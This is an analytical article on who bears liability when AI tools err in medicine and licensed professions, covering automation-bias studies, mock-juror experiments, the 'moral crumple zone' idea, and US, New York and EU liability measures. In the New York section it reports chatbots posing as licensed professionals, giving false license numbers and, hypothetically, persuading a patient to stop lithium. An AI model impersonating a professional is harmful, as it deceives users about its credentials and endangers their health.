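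Training doesn't solve the problem. In the summer of 2025, researchers asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its answers critically. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 percent chose to consult it, NEJM Clinician reports. The doctors offered flawed advice scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the others 85 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Since the average includes three cases with sound advice, the errors probably lowered scores by about twice as much in the cases they affected.

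*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger American experiment with a similar result. Using cases from real records, 259 clinicians in nine states decided whether to give each of three treatments to hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. On the questions that the AI got wrong, clinicians who worked without it chose correctly 62 percent of the time. Those who saw its wrong predictions chose correctly 50 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

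The most favorable evidence comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The software was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings done with its help, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis for the software's wrong one. At that rate, patients would rarely be harmed.

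The pathologists were still poor at catching errors. Their diagnosis matched the software's wrong one in 93 of the 120 readings, and in 81 of those they had also been wrong without its help. The published counts imply that pathologists alone were right in about 83 percent of readings, pathologists with AI in 91 percent, and the AI alone in 98 percent. Pathologists using the software were wrong at least 340 times when it was right, and they improved on a wrong prediction at most 27 times.

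Those were test cases with known answers, and software may do worse on unusual patients. But the result fits a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, and neither clearly beat the AI alone. This supports Khosla and Emanuel's argument that keeping a human in the loop can make care worse.

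These experiments don't show that the reviewer is useless, because they mostly gave the doctor and the software the same case to judge. A person adds more when she can find information the software never had, such as the hospital's kidney test in the apixaban example. The arbitrator could likewise open exhibit 14 and read the email that the software missed.

### What improves checking

More time helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned 38 correct judgments after wrong advice and fixed 29 mistaken ones after correct advice. The rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7 percent under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. The experts had committed to a judgment before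 seeing the AI's estimate, so that step alone does not prevent automation bias.

The time a reviewer needs depends on how hard the output is to check. A doctor can compare a dose with a label in seconds, but may need half an hour to establish that a 60-page file contains no record of physical therapy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer more as independent checking gets harder.

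Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. *From model failure to system harm* reports an earlier study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not significantly help. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes a study in which explanations did help clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. It also found that overreliance could follow a very reassuring explanation. Signals of the AI's confidence were among the features that helped clinicians match their trust to the software's ability.

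Software could be designed to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with half of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. These clinicians' accuracy rose only to 55 percent, compared with 62 percent without AI. They also failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent without AI. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no real product could do, so a real product would probably help less.

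### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases against radiologists (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, he missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One had no AI, and the other four varied what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rates.

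The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain case. The table also includes a 282-person follow-up experiment from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

| What the mock jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Over 56 percent |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50 percent |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33 percent |
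| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 percent |
| Follow-up: the AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 74.7 percent |
| Follow-up: the AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the result | 52.9 percent |

Bernstein attributes the penalty for disagreeing with AI to a belief that it "is magic and gets everything perfect." Jurors also see a biased sample of disagreements. A radiologist who dismisses a hundred false alarms and one real one would be sued only over the real one. That is a good reason to let jurors hear the software's error rates.

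The follow-up suggests that a doctor can remove most of the penalty by recording her own reading first, though this takes longer (AuntMinnie, *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*). According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Results from another field of medicine and another country are similar. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated a 2021 American study and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts carry great weight in malpractice cases. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The doctor had either followed or rejected an AI's advice on the dose, and that dose was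 either standard or unusual. On the scale of 1 to 7, higher ratings meant that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Americans rated a doctor who chose the unusual dose 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had recommended the standard dose. A doctor who chose the standard dose was rated 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 against its advice. In both cases, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by about 0.4 points. German physicians also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice. A gap of that size may not change many verdicts, but it makes agreement the safer choice for a worried doctor, who may hear this from her hospital's lawyers even if she never reads the study.

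### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and those who built it. She was describing people who had only limited control over what happened.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of how much water was left. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much, so they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had put up with trouble from a clogged pipe for weeks.

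Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they needed to lower it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

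Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made real mistakes. She writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known about the fault, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer.

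The later evidence supports part of her account. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although the software had misidentified the pedestrian and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The Tesla verdict fits her account less well. The jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault, but he had looked away from the road, and Tesla owes far more money than would be proportionate to its share of the fault.

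Two experiments tested more directly how people assign blame, and their results conflict somewhat. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 199 mock jurors divided fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and deleted business files. About 36 percent of them put some fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked all the jurors to divide the fault again. In 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of that fault to the user or the victim instead of assigning all of it to the company that deployed the AI.

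One participant had assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000, he would receive $15,000 less after this change in a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the blame. But the 73 percent figure includes people who only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Once the researchers allowed for that, extra blame fell on the user or victim in 27 percent of cases, a modest effect but still a worrying one for the people concerned.

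In the experiments in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), by contrast, people who blamed an AI did not blame its developer any less. Both results could be true, since people may hold a developer fully responsible when asked about it alone but give others a share when the percentages must add up to 100.

The radiologist studies can't settle the question, because the jurors decided only whether the radiologist was liable and had no software company to blame instead. But the studies suggest a correction to Elish's account. A doctor who made the same mistake as the AI fared no worse with jurors than one who had used no AI, and fared better if jurors knew the AI's error rate. Jurors put more blame on a doctor who overruled the AI.

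The law can make the person closest to an AI system's error pay for it, regardless of what jurors think. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses the term "liability sinks" for clinicians and safety drivers, who are often the easiest people to sue even if others are more at fault. Many professionals expect this. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a doctor trusts the machine and loses a patient to suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

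### The case for a signature

Unlike most participants in experiments, a doctor who can be sued or lose her license has a reason to read what she signs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the studies showing clear automation bias had paid online workers do tasks that meant nothing to them. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability among the things that seem to affect how strong the bias is.

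This is a good argument, but the clinicians in Pakistan and the United States were experts too, and wrong advice still misled them. They were working on written cases, though, and might have been more careful with real patients, when a mistake could get them sued. None of the trials of clinicians varied whether the reviewer was accountable for mistakes, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

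The signature also gives the injured person a clear defendant. The patient who bled on dabigatran can sue the doctor for malpractice and avoid the uncertain claims against a software company. Being able to collect matters more to him than whether the doctor and the software company split liability fairly. The arrangement is harder to defend from the doctor's side, because she can't correct the software, and the company that can may use her signature as a defense.

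People may also not feel responsible for a choice they barely have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and anyone could also reject them all. After a crash, people with one option felt less responsible than those with two or more. They had rejected that option in only 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it did nothing to save the drone.

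### Four conditions for a meaningful sign-off

*From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough without knowledge, room to think, authority and a real chance to intervene. The experiments and legal cases suggest four conditions that a statute or contract could require.

The reviewer needs enough time for the hardest part of the check. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each batched denial, enough to sign it but not to review it. A fixed minimum review time would waste effort on simple files, so a regulator would do better to compare how long reviewers kept files open with how long a careful check takes.

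The person signing off needs the underlying records as well as the software's summary, and a way to look for information the software didn't have. She should also see the software's known error rates. For risky decisions, she could write down her own view before seeing the draft. The mock-juror results suggest that this would protect her in court, and the note would show whether the software had changed her mind.

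The person who signs off must have the authority to change the result, ask for more evidence or stop the process, and her refusal must have an effect. The AAA's arbitrator has this authority, since she can rewrite the award. A reviewer who can only approve a draft or return it to the same software is closer to the drone overseer with one option.

Reviewers need to be able to refuse without penalty. They can face pressure to agree with the software from quotas, bonuses and their employer's finances. In Medicare's pilot, for example, the reviewer's employer loses a fee for each approval. Reviewers can also be sued for disagreeing, though a legislature could reduce that risk by providing that disagreement with software is not by itself evidence of carelessness. The patient could still prove that the doctor's reasons were bad.

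Even a reviewer with all four may miss errors, and the usual statistics won't show it. Utah uses the rate at which physicians agree with the software to help decide when to reduce review. An agreement rate of 98 percent could mean that the software is excellent or that the physicians approve nearly everything. A regulator could tell which by having the company plant known mistakes, as the researchers did in Pakistan, and block those orders before they reach a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted mistakes, their agreement on the other files would be evidence that the software is accurate. If they caught 10, the state would have no good reason to let the company cut back on review, and patients would need other protection.

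## Legislation that says in advance who pays

A doctor's signature gives an injured patient someone to sue, even if the doctor had little chance of catching the software's mistake. Legislators can instead decide before an accident who will owe compensation. Two bills in the US Congress, one in New York and a European Union directive do this, and they place the cost on different parties.

### Immunity for developers whose users are professionals

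Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make an AI developer immune from lawsuits over errors its product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. The bill defines a learned professional as a licensed or certified person who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment when using tools.

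To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden text that the software receives before a user types anything. The developer may black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason each time. It must also tell professionals clearly how the product is known to fail. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

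*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) presents this as a trade in which professionals get the information they need to choose tools and remain "ultimately responsible for the advice" they give. The disclosures would be useful to doctors, but the trade could leave them or their patients with large losses. Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool whether to renew a patient's dabigatran, the tool fails to account for his failing kidneys, and she follows its advice. He loses $400,000, and a jury would put 75 percent of the fault on the developer and 25 percent on the doctor. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the developer would owe $300,000 and the doctor $100,000. If the developer were immune, the bill would leave it to state law whether the doctor had to cover the other $300,000 or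 the patient went without it.

The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework would do nearly the opposite by making developers responsible for design. The immunity is also easier to get than the protection that makers of approved medical devices have had since *Riegel*. The FDA examines those devices first, but nobody would have to check a model card before the immunity applied.

The updating rule also has a gap. A developer that discovers a serious new way its product fails has 30 days to update the documents. If it learns on March 1 that the software ignores results from one laboratory, and a patient bleeds on March 20 as a result, the developer is still immune unless its conduct was reckless. After the deadline, the patient must show that the missing update caused his injury, and the developer would question whether his doctor ever read the documents.

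The immunity doesn't apply when no professional is using the tool. A company whose software renewed prescriptions by itself would face the same uncertain state-law claims as now. This gives companies a reason to put a licensed person somewhere in the process. A named prescriber who never looks at a renewal probably doesn't qualify, because she exercises no judgment. A doctor who approves a draft in ten seconds is a harder case. If the patient proved that she hadn't used her own judgment, he could keep his claim against the developer, and the same evidence would help his malpractice case against her.

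PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026. The bill's intended start date, December 1, 2025, has passed. Like H.R. 238, the bill on AI prescribing, it will lapse in early January unless Congress acts.

### A federal right to sue developers

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, saying parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

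The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make every AI system a product and let injured individuals sue its developer in federal court. They could win by proving any of the following:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't live up to an express promise.
- The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

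A claimant alleging careless design normally has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." A court may also infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This could help the patient on dabigatran, who may not know why the software missed his blood test, but he would still have to show that other causes were not the sole explanation.

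Because the claim would be federal, the *Riegel* rule against additional state requirements might not block it. Courts would have to work out how the new law fits with the FDA's approval of a device.

The bill would also void contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, such as the malpractice waiver and damages cap in Doctronic's terms of service.

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including hospitals and doctors. Under the bill, a deployer isn't liable merely for using the product. It becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. But if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed. For example, a rural clinic that bought scheduling software from a start-up could take on the start-up's entire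 liability if the start-up became insolvent. The clinic could claim the money back from the start-up, but the start-up would be unable to pay.

That rule is good for the victim and harsh on the clinic. It would probably push buyers to ask about a vendor's finances and insurance before signing, which large hospitals can do more easily than small practices. The definition of a deployer also seems too broad, because it includes personal use. Under a literal reading, someone who turned on Autopilot in her own car would be a deployer.

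The law firm Barnes & Thornburg raises another objection in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterward, and the firm thinks this may violate due process. The sponsors want predictable rules for business, but the bill lets states add stronger protections, so companies could still face different standards in each state. In late summer 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as only introduced. The bill will lapse at the same time as the RISE Act.

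### New York's bill on chatbots that pose as professionals

New York's S7263 covers chatbots in medicine, law, engineering, psychology and other licensed professions. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, says there are documented cases of chatbots giving users false medical license numbers. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she argued that people should have "the right to seek damages" when a chatbot claims to be a professional and gives them bad advice.

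The first version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred a chatbot's owner or operator from letting the chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It let an injured person sue for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was willful. The law firm Dechert (2026) pointed out that the bill covered multiple professions, unlike comparable measures in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee.

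Critics objected that the bill went well beyond impersonation. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) warned that it could apply to a doctor who used AI to draft her notes, or to a chatbot that said plainly that it wasn't a lawyer. The NYSBA Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies' *Memorandum in Support* (2026) backed the bill but urged lawmakers to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. It noted that the existing list of professions included interior design.

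The sponsors rewrote the bill on May 26, 2026. It now bars an operator from knowingly permitting a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person, and it exempts the operator when a user deliberately gets around the safeguards or terms of service. This narrower rule addresses most of the Business Council's complaint.

The rewrite also removed the right to sue for damages, although the bill's title still refers to "imposing liability for damages." Under the current text from the New York State Senate, only the attorney general can enforce the ban, through court orders and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Suppose a wellness site's chatbot claims for 30 days to be a licensed psychiatrist and persuades a patient to stop taking lithium. The operator could owe the state up to $450,000. The patient could report the chatbot on the attorney general's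 website, but would get money only if the court awarded it under its power to order "other remedies," or if an ordinary lawsuit succeeded.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the operator under either version. The Business Council called this strict liability for honest conduct. That objection had force against the first version, which could punish an operator whose chatbot never claimed to be a doctor. It is much weaker against the second, because giving users a false license number is dishonest even under a banner reading "AI chatbot".

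Other wording may help operators more. The bill presumes that an operator knows a chatbot can't lawfully practice a profession, but not that it knows what its chatbot told a particular user. A company could claim it never knew about Dr. Reed. It could also use its terms of service to forbid users from asking the chatbot to play a doctor, then invoke the exemption when someone did.

The operator is the business that runs the chatbot. If a pharmacy chain licenses a model from an AI company, the pharmacy chain, not the AI company, answers for the impersonation.

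The bill went back to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, and the legislature adjourned for the year that day. It isn't among the passed AI bills described in MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. The two-year session ends this month, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York did enact a separate law restricting companion chatbots to protect children, according to Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

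### Europe's no-fault rule for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the only one of the four measures that lawmakers have adopted. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, whereas American defendants can still argue that software is not one. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

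The new rules cover products placed on the market from December 9, 2026 onward. The published text originally applied to products placed on the market after December 9, but in May the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed that date to December 8. Software already on sale stays under the old rules, but it can become a new product if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it.

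The directive excludes services but covers the products used to provide them. A doctor's advice is a service, while the diagnostic software she licenses is a product. The directive also treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer and covers the product's first commercial use, so a company can be liable for software it keeps to itself even if it sells only the result, such as a renewed prescription. Digital services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, count as parts of the product.

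The directive doesn't count information as a product, so it excludes the contents of an e-book. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong answer is also information. That defense seems weak when the software acts on its own answer by sending an order to a pharmacy, but a court might accept it for a program that only gives answers.

The directive also covers fewer kinds of harm than the AI LEAD Act would.

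| Harm | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A patient bleeds after software misses a kidney test | Covered | Covered |
| A chatbot's advice causes severe distress | Covered, perhaps only if highly offensive to a reasonable person | Only if it damages psychological health in a medically recognized way |
| Software deletes a family's photographs | Perhaps, as property | Covered, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
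| A forecast leads an insurer to stop paying for nursing care | Financial loss counts, though Medicare law may interfere | Not covered unless her health suffers |
| Software lets the deadline pass on a small firm's unpaid invoice | Financial loss counts, but a company may have no right to sue | Not covered |

The last row reflects an oddity in the American bill. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, but the section on lawsuits mentions only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers.

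For people the directive does cover, its rules on evidence are more generous than American law in some respects. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is thousands of lines of software logs.

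The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Where the law requires the product to keep a log, failing to keep one can count as breaking a safety rule. If the case is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to her injury even after disclosure, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

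A European court could have presumed a defect when Tesla failed to hand over the Miami crash data. Under the directive, someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, though the victim's own carelessness can. If Autopilot were defective under these rules, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation instead of 33 percent, even though the driver was mostly to blame.

Companies can't contract out of this liability, and countries can't cap it. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense may help AI developers, whose systems can fail in ways that nobody predicted. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. The two provisions will probably lead to a lot of litigation.

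An EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until each country writes it into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August 2026. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the fall. Until a country adopts its law, people injured there may have to rely on the old rules.

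The national laws may also differ. Finland won't allow the defense based on scientific knowledge, and Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for "excessive difficulties," which Reed Smith suggests may conflict with the directive.

### The European law that failed

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that someone was at fault, such as a company that used an AI system carelessly. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes its main tools, which included court orders requiring AI providers to disclose evidence and a presumption, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the harm.

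The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement." Some members of the European Parliament and some governments resisted the withdrawal, according to Kroet (2025), *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. Others had doubted the need for the proposal. One parliamentary committee called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

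The loss matters most to people whose harm the product directive doesn't cover. If software wrongly refuses someone a loan, or ranks her lower because of her ethnic background, she can't use the new presumptions for that harm alone. She has to prove her case under national law or anti-discrimination rules, usually with less information than the company has.

### A right to sue and the money to pay

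None of the four measures requires an AI company to carry insurance. The EU directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. The AI LEAD Act makes the deployer pay instead, which helps only if the deployer has money or insurance.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, which typically pay for injuries to other people, so a business that assumes its policy covers its software may be wrong. If a policy excludes any injury "arising from" AI, the insurer could refuse a claim even when the software contributed only slightly and an employee made the larger mistake. A narrower exclusion might apply only to decisions that the software made alone. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to check the exclusions in their product, cyber and technology policies, since the directive now covers harms such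 as lost data and psychological injury.

A company can buy insurance written for AI, as Doctronic says it has done. The policy's limit matters to patients because a software fault can injure many people before anyone notices it, while a careless doctor rarely harms dozens in the same week. Suppose an update causes a program to miss the same test for 30 patients, and each loses $400,000, for a total of $12 million. A policy with a total limit of $1 million would pay each patient about $33,000, or 8 percent of the loss, before legal costs.

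Many professional policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If a start-up closes in June and a patient learns in September that its software missed his disease, there may be no insurer left to pay him. Clients of English law firms are better protected, because their insurance must continue after a firm closes.

If the company has no insurance, an injured person can be compensated only from the company's assets. A start-up may own little besides its software, and a lender may have first claim on that. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings is unlikely to take such a case, however strong it is. The EU's presumptions would make it easier to prove a defect, but not to collect damages from a company that can't pay them.

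This gives the RISE Act its best practical argument. Doctors usually carry malpractice insurance and start-ups may not, so sending the claim to the doctor could get the patient paid. The argument fails if malpractice insurers also start to exclude AI. The developer would then be immune and the doctor uninsured, and the patient could be worse off than under current law.

Lawmakers could make the right to sue worth more by requiring insurance before the software is used, as Texas does for robotaxis. For software that treats patients, the required cover should depend on how many people one fault could affect, so a program with 100,000 patients would need far more than one with 500. The cost would fall hardest on small companies. If no insurer offered affordable cover, the requirement would amount to a ban, and lawmakers would have to choose between keeping the software off the market and paying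 for some of its mistakes from a public or industry fund.
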